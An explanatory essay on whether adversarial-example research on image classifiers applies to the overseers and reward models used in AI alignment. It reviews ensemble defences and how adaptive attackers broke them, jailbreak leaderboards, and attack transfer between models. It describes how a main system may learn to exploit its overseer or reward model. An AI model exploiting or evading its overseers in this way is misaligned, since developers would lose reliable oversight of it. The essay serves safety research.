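# Do adversarial findings from image classifiers apply to overseers that read natural language?

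## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

Work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, depends heavily on overseers. An overseer is a person, a language model or a group of them that reads an input and returns a judgement that training or a decision depends on. A human rater who scores a chatbot's answers is an overseer, and so is a model that replaces the rater. Every overseer will judge some inputs badly. A system rewarded for high scores during training may drift towards producing those inputs without anyone intending it.

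The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed security amplification as part of a larger scheme he devised. Security amplification would combine many fallible overseers into a group that is harder to attack than any member. Doubters often point to more than a decade of experiments on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Tiny changes to a picture fooled these programs, the same change often fooled several of them, and combining weak defences gave little protection. But an overseer that reads an argument and reasons about it is very different from a program that labels pictures, and it isn't obvious which of the findings apply to such overseers.

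### The vocabulary of the image experiments

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model give a wrong output. In the standard image case, it looks to a person like an ordinary photograph. An attacker with access to the classifier's internals calculates which direction of change in each pixel raises the classifier's error, changes every pixel slightly in that direction, and repeats.

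Attackers in these experiments work under a norm bound, a limit on how much they may change the image. They may replace the original picture *x* with any picture *x′* in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than some ε, written ‖*x* − *x′*‖∞ ≤ ε. A common choice of ε is 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The bound keeps the experiment well defined, because a picture of a cat can be changed so much that it no longer shows a cat, but real attackers don't have to stay within it.

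Transfer means that an attack built against one model also works on another. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, built attacks on a network called ResNet-50, using 1,000 images and a perturbation bound of 16/255. One standard method fooled ResNet-50 99.9% of the time. The same attacks fooled VGG-16, a network of the same broad family, 57.9% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 14.5% of the time. A stronger method raised the last two figures to 84.6% and 46.3%.

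An ensemble runs several models or detectors on the same input and combines their outputs, for example by a vote. Its designers hope that an attack that fools one member will not fool the others.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. Defences that stop only attackers who are unaware of them tend to look much better than they are, so results against adaptive attackers matter most here.

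### Failing at random and failing under attack

Christiano's larger scheme is iterated amplification. It starts with a weak overseer, perhaps a person, and has many copies of it work together on a question too hard for one. Developers then train a single model to imitate the group, a step called distillation. Copies of that model form the next group, and the cycle repeats. If the first overseer has a flaw, the imitator will probably copy it, so the scheme needs a way to remove flaws as it goes.

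Christiano splits that need into two problems. One, reliability amplification, is to combine agents that fail at random into a group that fails less often. Suppose three copies of an overseer each fail on 1% of inputs, independently, and the group takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong only if at least two copies fail on the same input, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. This cuts the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty, and adding more copies reduces it further.

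This holds only if the copies fail independently. If the copies are identical and an input fools one because of its content, it fools all three, and the vote is unanimous and wrong. Even if only a tenth of the 1% consists of inputs that fool every copy, the vote fails on at least 0.1% of inputs, however many copies are added. An attacker also doesn't choose inputs at random, and one who finds an input that fools every copy can use it every time.

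Christiano's illustration uses himself as the overseer. He supposes that he might feel an irresistible urge to do harm once in a million days. A large group of copies of him could reduce that to something like once in a billion days, because it is very unlikely that more than one of them would have the urge at the same moment. But a clever argument might also convince him that he ought to sabotage the group's work, and if ten copies of him heard that argument, it would convince all of them.

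Security amplification is an attempt to combine agents into a group for which bad inputs are harder to find than for any single member. Christiano prefers to measure security by this difficulty rather than by the share of inputs that are bad, because a bad input that nobody could find with any feasible effort won't come up in practice. He hopes that each round of amplification multiplies the difficulty, so that after enough rounds the remaining attacks are too hard to find.

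### Where a vulnerability comes from

Christiano's proposal, security amplification, targets only the flaws that a model inherits from the human at the start of the chain. People fall for tricks, give in to threats, and misread badly designed interfaces, and a model that imitates people well will reproduce those failures. Other flaws arise in the learning process, when the trained model misjudges inputs that the original it was meant to imitate would have judged correctly. Christiano says that security amplification does not remove these flaws and that they need separate treatment. At best, the scheme would yield a model as secure as the learning algorithm that produced it.

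The distinction matters for interpreting the image experiments. In the classic image attack, a person looking at the altered photograph still sees what was there before, so the human who supplied the training labels would have labelled it correctly. The flaw is therefore a learned one, of a kind that security amplification was never meant to fix.

The image results can't show that flaws inherited from people are impossible to filter out, since they hardly concern such flaws. But they do bear on distillation, which iterated amplification needs because the group would otherwise grow to require too much computation to run. The final model comes straight from a training run. If training reliably produces models with easily found bad inputs, the care taken over the human's weaknesses may achieve little.

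Dividing a task among the group can also cause errors. Breaking up a task resembles programming, and whoever does it can introduce bugs that neither the human nor the training process had.

### Does alignment need robustness to adversarial inputs at all?

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing participant in alignment debates, pressed Christiano on this shortly before Christiano published the proposal in October 2016. Dai agreed that thinking like a security engineer is a good habit. But he hoped either that controlling AI would not be so much like computer security that systems had to withstand adversarial inputs, or that some solution would avoid this requirement.

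Christiano answered by limiting which attackers a system must withstand. He argued that a sufficiently powerful attacker can always win, if only by breaking into the building. He would be content with a system that withstands any attacker no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce. On this view, ordinary security holes are a problem because an attacker can exploit them without being much smarter than the defender.

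Dai could not see how the narrower target made the job easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system. One is to prove that it is secure, but it is very hard to state "no smarter than the best AI we could build" precisely enough to use in a proof. The other is to find the holes first and fix them, which fails against an attacker even slightly smarter than the people looking. Christiano thought the only serious contender was a version of the second, in which red teams search for failures and developers train on what they find. Dai replied that a red team finds only the kinds of hole its abilities allow, and that the human who judges its discoveries will fail to recognise some catastrophes even when shown them.

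Christiano replied by describing the hope behind security amplification, which is to assume that most inputs are fine to begin with and find a procedure that shrinks the set of bad ones each time it runs. If such a procedure exists, it answers Dai's complaint about red teams, because nobody has to list the vulnerabilities in advance. Christiano's candidate is meta-execution, in which each agent handles only small parts of the input and of the reasoning about it. He thought it plausible, but his largest uncertainty was whether it could work at all, and he later added that meta-execution cannot work on its own. He did not say that alignment could do without robustness, so Dai's original hope went unanswered.

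### The case that helpers will be exploitable

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, is the fullest statement of the opposing view. It distinguishes a main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems, which train or check the main one. An overseer is one kind of helper. The essay argues that most alignment proposals assume helpers will stay reliable under pressure, and that this assumption is false.

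The pressure to exploit the helper is greatest where the helper supplies the training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict what human raters would say, then train the main system to earn a high reward from it. The main system's training therefore partly selects for exploiting the reward model. The essay rates the risk of exploitation as high for this method and for debate between AI systems, and as medium for iterated amplification. In iterated amplification, a model puts questions to copies of itself and has every incentive to avoid questions that would make it fail, so the pressure to exploit is low. But the model is also well placed to know its own weak spots, so its ability to exploit them is high, and one bad answer deep in a tree of sub-questions could spread to the rest. The essay connects this danger to security amplification.

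*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* favours an ensemble of independent helpers of different kinds, in the hope that at least one will raise the alarm. It warns against simply trusting their combined output, because an attack on one helper often works on others, and a main system could combine attacks aimed at different helpers.

Image classifiers supply part of the evidence. One of the best defences of the time classified 74% of ordinary images correctly, and 43% of images under attack at a bound of 4/255. The more striking evidence comes from the board game Go. FAR.AI researchers trained an adversary that beat a superhuman version of the program KataGo in 97% of games, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo can also search ahead by running its network repeatedly before it moves, and the essay treats this search as an analogue of amplification.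 Searching 32 positions was enough to defeat the first adversary, which had won 99% of games against KataGo without search. A later adversary still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions, although searching about 2,000 is enough to make it strongly superhuman.

This is the best evidence in the essay against amplification as such, but it is limited because KataGo's search doesn't divide up the position. The search runs the network many times, each time on the whole board, so it resembles the ten Pauls more closely than it resembles a group that has divided up the argument.

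Critics of the essay have questioned whether the reward model needs to be robust. They argue that if people keep rating the main system's latest outputs, they will see the exploits and mark them down, and the reward model will learn from those ratings. Poor robustness would then only mean that more human ratings are needed. The essay's defenders replied that this could require vastly more ratings, and that training on known attacks had so far left models vulnerable to new ones. Neither argument helps when an input also fools the human raters.

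The essay gave a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would be solved after, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. It also acknowledged that most of the research behind these estimates studied settings very different from alignment. Defence is harder when attackers need not keep to a norm bound, as real ones need not, but it may be easier in alignment if a system only needs to avoid catastrophic errors.

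### How FAR.AI's view has moved

FAR.AI has since tested language models directly. In October 2024 its co-founder Adam Gleave still judged that attackers had a large advantage. His *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) described experiments on models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters that read a text and put it in one of two classes, such as harmful or harmless, which is close to what a simple overseer does. Larger models resisted attack somewhat better, but training on attacks helped much more than size alone. Doubling the computing power used for this training doubled the computing power an attacker needed, though the defender was still using orders of magnitude more than the attacker. Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025), including Gleave, found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that attackers were ahead on every model studied, but saw signs that training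 larger models this way might favour defenders in the long run.

By the summer of 2026, the situation had changed more sharply. FAR.AI tested four leading models with the same set of jailbreaks, which are text inputs that make a language model give output it was trained to refuse. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, single attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that it cost less than $300 each to break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every jailbreak in the set, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its method would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal one. The test did not include attackers who adjust each attempt based on the last refusal. According to Gleave, experts still find universal jailbreaks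 in the strongest models, though it takes them weeks.

In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about these results, Gleave said that after years of arguing that attackers had the advantage, he now thinks defenders do, at least when the attacker wants detailed help with something harmful over many turns. One reason he gave is that developers can stack different kinds of defence. The other is that the attacker's task is much harder than changing an image's label with noise, because the model has to understand the harmful purpose and assist with it for thousands of words without any monitor detecting it.

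It is doubtful how far this applies to overseers. Gleave was talking about outsiders who misuse a model, and his second reason depends on the length of the output. An overseer often returns only a score or a yes or no, so an attacker needs just one wrong judgement. In this respect, an overseer is closer to an image classifier than to the chatbot in his example. Stacked defences could still help if they fail on different inputs.

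### Three differences

Three features of language might separate these overseers from image classifiers. The first is that text is discrete. An attacker can't change a word slightly the way he can change a pixel, so searching by small changes, which works well on images, gives way to trial and error. But an attacker on text has no norm bound and can write anything at any length. Gleave reported in 2024 that even adding random fragments of text until something worked did surprisingly well against some of his small models.

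An attack in text can also be an argument, which a person can read and inspect in a way that nobody can inspect a pattern of pixel noise. This should help the defence. But reading a persuasive falsehood may deceive both the model and the person checking it, whereas an image that fools a classifier does not fool a person looking at it. That would make the falsehood an inherited vulnerability, the kind that security amplification is meant to address and that the image experiments barely tested.

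The last difference is decomposition, which means splitting an input or task so that each member of a group sees only part of it. Christiano's answer to the ten Pauls is that none of them should hear the whole argument. An image ensemble doesn't test this idea because every member receives the whole image.

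## What did the experiments on combined image defences show?

Experiments on image ensembles can still show whether several weak defences make a strong one when each defence receives the whole image. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) believed they were the first to study this question. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, they found that three quite different combinations provided little protection. Most combinations tested since then have also provided little protection. The few that did better differ from the rest in ways that help explain why the others failed.

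### The 2017 experiments

The attacker in these experiments knew the design of each network, its parameters and how the defence worked. The researchers used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits in grey) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks). They drew 100 test images at random from each, dropped those the classifier already got wrong, and attacked the rest.

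They set no fixed norm bound. Instead, a search looked for the smallest change that would work on each image, by minimising

‖*x′* − *x*‖² + *c* · *J*(*x′*)

where *J* is a penalty that falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong answer, and *c* sets how heavily that penalty counts against the size of the change. The size, or distortion, is the straight-line distance between the two images: square the change in every pixel value, add up the squares and take the root, with black as 0 and white as 1. On an MNIST digit, a distortion of 1.4 is enough to turn two pixels from black to white, or to shift all 784 pixels by about 5% of the brightness range. A good defence should push the smallest successful distortion up until anyone could see the change. The search can overestimate this minimum, since a better search might find a smaller change.

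Weilin Xu and colleagues had proposed one of the three combinations, feature squeezing, earlier that year. It runs the classifier on a picture and two degraded copies, and raises an alarm if the predicted probabilities differ too much between any two of the three. One copy has fewer colour levels, which should remove small changes spread over many pixels. The other has gone through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood and should remove large changes to a few pixels. Xu's team had measured a detection accuracy of 99.74% against attackers unaware of the defence.

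He and colleagues first attacked each part alone. Reducing MNIST images to one bit of colour, which makes every pixel either black or white, raised the average distortion needed to fool the classifier from 1.38 to 3.86. Reducing CIFAR-10 images to three bits raised it from 0.214 to 0.945. The CIFAR-10 increase is more than fourfold, but if the distortion is spread evenly, it only rises from about 1 step in 255 on every colour value to about 4. The median filter barely helped. On MNIST, the 3×3 filter that had worked best for Xu's team lowered the distortion needed from 1.38 to 1.29. A 2×2 filter raised it to 1.57, and a 5×5 filter lowered it sharply to 0.612. On CIFAR-10, the filter lowered it from 0.214 to 0.205.

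An attack on the full detector had to change the classifier's answer while keeping all three sets of probabilities close together, and it succeeded on every image. The average distortion was 4.76 on MNIST, 23% more than for colour reduction alone, and 0.601 on CIFAR-10, less than the 0.945 for colour reduction alone. The earlier CIFAR-10 search had probably missed some smaller changes, since an attack that gets past the detector will usually fool the reduced-colour copy too. The detector gave these successful attacks an average disagreement score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 it gave the original photographs.

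Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné designed the specialists+1 ensemble, which combines a generalist network that chooses among all ten digits with 20 specialists. Each digit has two specialists, one covering only the digits that attacks most often confuse with it and the other covering the remaining digits. If the generalist and every specialist that covers a digit choose that digit, the system averages their outputs. Otherwise it averages all 21 outputs, and the resulting low confidence marks the input as suspect. Abbasi and Gagné assumed that no attacker could fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists at once.

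To test this, He and colleagues picked a wrong digit at random for each image and searched for a change that would make every relevant network choose that digit with more confidence than they usually have on ordinary images. They succeeded every time, with an average distortion of 3.87. Fooling a single generalist network with similar confidence took 3.65, so adding twenty networks raised the distortion needed by 6%. They tested only MNIST because the ensemble was too inaccurate on CIFAR-10 before any attack.

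The last combination also gave little protection, even though it addressed one possible reason the others failed, which is that their parts were too alike. Different teams had independently designed its three detectors. Two were networks trained to tell adversarial examples from ordinary images, one using the pixels and the other using the classifier's internal layers. The third, from Feinman and colleagues, checked whether an image's representation in the classifier's final hidden layer was close to those of ordinary images. The system rejected an image if any detector flagged it. On CIFAR-10, fooling the undefended classifier required a distortion of 0.11, and fooling it while evading all three detectors required 0.18. This is 60% more, but still less than the distortion from changing every colour value by one step out of 255.

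### Members that disagree can still share a failure

He and colleagues suspected that transfer was making the attacker's job easier, so they built attacks against each detector alone and tried them on the other two. The results were mixed:

| Attack built against | Also fooled pixel network | Also fooled internal-layer network | Also fooled Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel network | – | 43% | 96% |
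| Internal-layer network | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

An attack aimed at only one of the three detectors would often have failed. However, an attacker who knows about all three can search for a change that defeats them together, and the experiments produced such changes close to the original images. An ensemble can therefore be insecure even if its members disagree about most attacks, because an adaptive attacker needs only one failure that they all share. Low transfer of attacks between members is encouraging, but it doesn't show that shared failures are rare or hard to find.

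Christiano wants security amplification to make bad inputs harder to find, but this experiment measured distortion, which is how far a bad input lies from a good one. In principle, a defence could leave bad inputs nearby and still make them extremely hard to find. That didn't happen here, as no attack took more than about three minutes to compute per image. However, the experiment covered only three combinations of small networks, with at most 100 images per test, and He and colleagues allowed that someone might yet find a combination that works.

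### How an aggregation rule can hide an attack

Many defences have looked strong because the attacks used to test them missed their weaknesses. A common cause is gradient masking, in which the classifier can still be fooled but its gradient, the direction that most increases its error, no longer leads to a successful attack. An attacker who follows the gradient then goes the wrong way or gets stuck. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, all meant to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking, and the researchers developed ways around it.

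Ensembles can mask gradients by accident in many ways, and one prominent recent design did so. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built an ensemble out of a single network. Their design stacks several copies of the picture at different resolutions, each with random noise and small shifts, and classifies the whole stack. It also trains a separate classifier on each of several internal layers and combines their answers. They had noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the features in its intermediate layers often still look like those of a dog. To change the combined answer, an attacker would have to fool many layers at once.

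Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, proved that if the average of two classifiers gives a wrong answer, at least one of the two must be wrong. One wrong classifier can be enough, because an extreme score can pull the average to the wrong class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a rule called CrossMax to prevent this, taking the idea from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest score that any layer gave that class. Finally, it takes a middling value for each class, such as the third-highest, so that one extreme score can't decide the result.

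The defence's reported robust accuracy was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, under the usual bound of 8/255. These figures matched or beat the best networks then available, even though the defence didn't use adversarial training. In that standard method, which takes a lot of computation, developers generate attacks during training and teach the network the right answers to them.

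Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that CrossMax and the random noise were masking the gradient. For each class, the output depends on whichever layer ranks third, and the gradient shows how to change that layer's score. A small step can put a different layer in third place, which changes the direction of the next gradient. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had seen this shifting as a strength of the design. The noise further hinders the attacker because each run of the network gives a slightly different gradient. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the classifier's error around an image, the surface had many spikes.

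They also checked whether the attack used in the original test was strong enough to be informative. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack. It found one in only 60% of these checks, so its failure to find an adversarial example can't establish that none exists.

Their main remedy was simple. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, built attacks against that version, and used those attacks on the real defence. They also averaged the gradient over many draws of the noise. On 100 test images from each collection, using the publicly released version of the defence, accuracy fell as follows:

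| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| A longer gradient attack on the full defence | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same attack, built on the plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With the noise averaged out | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Removing CrossMax while building the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than any other step beyond AutoAttack. Much of CrossMax's apparent protection therefore worked only against one way of searching for adversarial images.

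The first version of the evaluation, from November 2024, also had a serious error, which led it to report accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) explained the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the limit of 8/255 to changes from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture. The total change could therefore reach 160/255, more than half the brightness range. Zhang's team acknowledged the mistake. The figures above come from the corrected 2025 version, which also includes results from a second team that had been testing the defence separately.

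Fort still disputes how weak the defence is. In preliminary tests of a stronger version than the public one, he measured accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under a properly bounded attack. He also noticed that some successful attacks changed what people saw. At a lecture he showed two attacked pictures with a short list of possible classes, and most of the audience agreed with the fooled classifier, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. Two pictures and a restricted list are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their attacks made changes a person could interpret. But when people and classifiers make the same mistake, the image doesn't fit the standard description of an adversarial example, which assumes that a person would still classify it correctly.

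### A vote that comes with a proof

Image ensembles don't always fail. In randomised smoothing, many copies of one network vote on a picture, and each copy receives it with different random noise added. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no sufficiently small change to the picture can alter the result.

Let *f* be the original network and let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the class that *f* picks most often over all possible draws of the noise. Suppose *f* picks the leading class with probability at least *p*ᴬ and any other class with probability at most *p*ᴮ. Then the vote stays the same for every change whose straight-line length is less than

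*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*ᴬ) − Φ⁻¹(*p*ᴮ))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If there are only two classes, σ is 0.5 and the network answers "cat" on 90% of noisy copies, then *R* is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The proof works because the attacker can only move the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If he moves it a little, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, and the network gives the same answers as before in the overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case, a network whose mistakes all lie in the direction the attacker moves. Even then, "cat" keeps its majority until the cloud has moved by *R*. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works inside, so it holds for networks of any size. In practice, nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so the classifier estimates them from a large sample of noisy copies,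 and the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability.

This ensemble is about as uniform as possible because every member is the same network, and its protection comes from varying their inputs. *Ensemble everything everywhere* also adds noise, but it bases each decision on a single run, and there is no proof that the noise will outweigh an attacker's change.

The certified guarantee covers only small changes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer on 49% of images against changes of length up to 0.5. This fell to 37% at length 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A length of 1.0 allows 100 pixels to change by 25 steps each, out of 255. Changing every colour value in a typical ImageNet picture by 8 steps would give a length of about 12, far more than any of these limits. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes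 but obscures the picture, so accuracy on unattacked images fell from 67% for the classifier certified at 0.5 to 44% for the one certified at 3.0.

A group of separately trained networks can also have a certified guarantee. In *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, Jonas and Evans (2020) trained networks on MNIST to resist different attacks, such as attacks on even digits or attacks on odd ones. They then averaged the networks' outputs. An average of several networks is mathematically one larger network, so they could apply existing methods of proof to it. A single network trained to resist every kind of attack was certifiably correct on 72.7% of test images, compared with 78.1% for a pair of specialised networks and 85.6% for a group of ten. The group was more secure than a single network, but only on simple digits, because the method needed too much computation for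 harder images.

### When do differences between members help?

Designers of ensembles often try to make the members' gradients point in different directions, so that an input change that fools one member has little effect on another. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *TRS* that this isn't enough, because two classifiers can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere while their class boundaries run side by side. A small step across one boundary then usually crosses the other.

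Their theorem limits how often an attack aimed at a chosen wrong label can fool two models, F and G, at once. For small enough changes, the probability is at most

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ − ε*B*(1 + √((1 + *S*)/2)) − βε²)

ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average errors on ordinary images, ℓ is the lowest error either model assigns to the attacker's chosen label, and ε is the size of the change. *B* is the largest gradient. *S* is the greatest similarity between the two gradients, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. β measures how abruptly the gradients change as the image changes, so a low β means the models are smooth.

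As an invented example, suppose both average errors are 0.1, ℓ is 4 and ε*B* is 1. If the models are smooth, with βε² at 0.2, identical gradients give a limit of about 11% and perpendicular gradients a limit of just under 10%. If βε² is 1.9, perpendicular gradients give a limit of 51% and identical ones give 200%, which rules nothing out. In this example, smoothness lowers the limit more than differing gradients do. The limit also depends on worst cases over all possible inputs, and smoothness is hard to enforce directly. The practical training method, also called TRS, therefore only encourages smoothness and differing gradients, and does so only around the training images.

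Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the theory. They trained one ensemble only for differences between its models' gradients, and another, called TRS, for smoothness as well. Under an attack of 50 small steps with a bound of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), the first ensemble's robust accuracy was 0.0% and TRS's was 50.5%. A weaker attack, which takes a single step at twice the bound, would have misled them, because the first ensemble scored 56.1% against it and TRS scored 44.2%.

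Even TRS weakened quickly as the bound grew, falling to 15.1% at 0.02. On MNIST, TRS kept 85% against the 50-step attack at a bound of 0.15. An attack called EAD reduced it to 1.4% at the attack's stronger setting. EAD balances stealth against effectiveness instead of using a fixed limit per pixel.

### Where image ensembles stand now

Philippon and Gagné (2023) wrote in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that most ensemble defences were still vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Gagné had helped design the specialists that failed in 2017, and the new design again gave members different jobs. Each member learned its own way of dividing the classes into groups, and their combined answers formed a code that identified the class. This design resisted adaptive attacks better than ordinary ensembles did.

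Researchers now usually combine ensembles with adversarial training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, compared several such methods on CIFAR-10, each with three small networks and a perturbation bound of about 8/255. TRS reached a robust accuracy of 39% under AutoAttack, and an older method that rewards members for differing in their less likely guesses reached 36%. Their own method, which has each member concentrate on the images that the other two disagree about, did best at 52%. Using networks of three different depths, or adding a fourth network, raised its accuracy only to about 53%.

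TRS kept just 15% accuracy at a smaller perturbation bound in the 2021 experiments, which didn't use adversarial training. The set-ups differ, but the rise to 39% suggests that adversarial training provides much of the protection in the newer ensembles.

Single networks still achieve the strongest results. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 defended models, the most robust CIFAR-10 entry is one large adversarially trained network that correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.28% of attacked ones. Comparing it with three small networks isn't fair, but larger ensembles haven't outperformed it either. On RobustBench, the public leaderboard from which the survey draws, an ensemble called MixedNUTS ranks sixth on CIFAR-10, with 69.71% robust accuracy.

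MixedNUTS pairs a robust network with another classifier, and the main gain is in accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-100, it classifies 83.08% of them correctly, against 75.22% for the single network at the top of the RobustBench ranking. Its robust accuracy is slightly lower, at 41.80% against 42.66%, so the second classifier reduces the loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with robustness but does not add robustness.

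### What the failed defences had in common

In the ensembles that failed, every member worked from the whole image. Abbasi and Gagné's specialists were trained for different tasks, but all 21 received the same altered digit. Feature squeezing gave two of its three branches a degraded copy, but it degraded every image by the same fixed rules, so the attacker could allow for them. Of the defences that did not fail, randomised smoothing has the strongest proof. It adds different random noise to each copy of the image. Defences that give each voter only a piece of the image make the voters' inputs differ even more.

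The attackers also had full access to the networks, so they could follow gradients. A few components, such as colour reduction and CrossMax, blocked this, but the attackers got around them by restarting from random points or by attacking a similar system without those components. They never faced a difficulty comparable to finding a bad input without gradients to guide them.

All the main results concern small changes, either because the rules imposed a norm bound or because the researchers measured the smallest distortion that worked. Real attackers don't have to stay within such a limit, and the certified guarantees don't apply beyond it.

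Finally, nearly all the ensemble members were networks of related designs, trained on the same images and labels. Feinman's detector used a different statistical method, but it took its input from a layer of the classifier it was protecting. Wang and colleagues' attacks transferred far less well to a vision transformer, which suggests that similarity between members matters. None of the failed ensembles described here combined designs that differed this much.

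## Why does one attack fool several models, and does the reason hold for text?

An attacker usually alters a picture using the gradients of one network. It isn't obvious why the same alteration should fool another network with different weights and sometimes a different design. The reason matters for a group of overseers because it determines whether separately trained overseers will fail on the same attacks.

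### Fragile patterns in the training data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that one attack can fool several models because of patterns in their training data. A classifier learns any pattern that helps it predict the label, whether or not people can see it. Suppose there are two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and a feature *f* that assigns a number to each image *x*. The feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero on average. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Some features are useful but not robust, so they predict the label well on ordinary images, but a tiny change can reverse them. Networks trained on similar images tend to learn the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features fools all the networks that learned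 them.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network put it in a different class, then relabelled the image as that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person the whole collection looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. In the harshest version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that had learned the visible shapes would have misclassified almost every test image. The new network got 43.7% right, when guessing would give 10%. With wrong labels chosen at random, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after training on the original images. The tiny changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

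Ilyas and colleagues then trained networks of five designs on images made by attacking a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks on ResNet-50, as the theory predicts. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer, and a network trained on them did not become a good classifier. His result supports the explanation of transfer, but it also means that fragile features are not the only source of adversarial examples, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged.

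### Image attacks that failed to transfer

Results from vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, are harder to explain this way. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 such models with image jailbreaks, which are altered pictures that make a model comply with many different harmful requests. The researchers attacked 30 models one at a time and always succeeded, but the resulting images had little or no effect on any other model, even when the two models shared a vision component or an underlying language model.

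Images built to attack a group of eight models worked on all eight but again failed on models outside the group. Attacking eight models together took about as many steps as attacking one. As with He and colleagues' three image detectors, low transfer between models gave little protection against an attacker with access to every model in the group.

Attacks did transfer partially between almost identical models. Schaeffer and colleagues scored how harmful and helpful the models' answers were. An image that raised the attacked model's score to about 87.5% raised the scores of three closely related models from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. These three models had started from the same weights and trained on the same data plus some extra. Training the attacked model further also weakened the attack. After three passes through the data instead of one, the model scored about 40% with the image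 and about 30% without any attack.

An attacker with eight models closely related to a target could usually build an image that was almost fully effective against it. The exception was a model that developers had trained in two stages instead of one.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed that transfer depends on where an attack enters the model. They begin with a network that converts an input *x* into a list of *H* numbers, its internal representation φ(*x*). The output is a weighted sum of those numbers:

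*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

A second network uses the same representation, but rotated. For a rotation *Q*, its representation is *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and its weights are *Q*ᵀ*w*. The two rotations cancel when the network multiplies these together, so both networks give the same output for every input.

An attack on the input replaces *x* with *x* + δ. The networks agree on every input, including this one, so the attack transfers perfectly. An attack on the representation instead adds δ to the internal numbers. It shifts the first network's output by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · (*Q*δ). For a given length of δ, the attack that does most damage to the first network points along *w*. The fraction of its effect that survives in the second network is

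*R* = *w* · (*Qw*) / ‖*w*‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between *w* and its rotated version. If the rotation turns *w* by 60 degrees, the attack keeps half its effect. Beyond 90 degrees it pushes the second network's output in the opposite direction.

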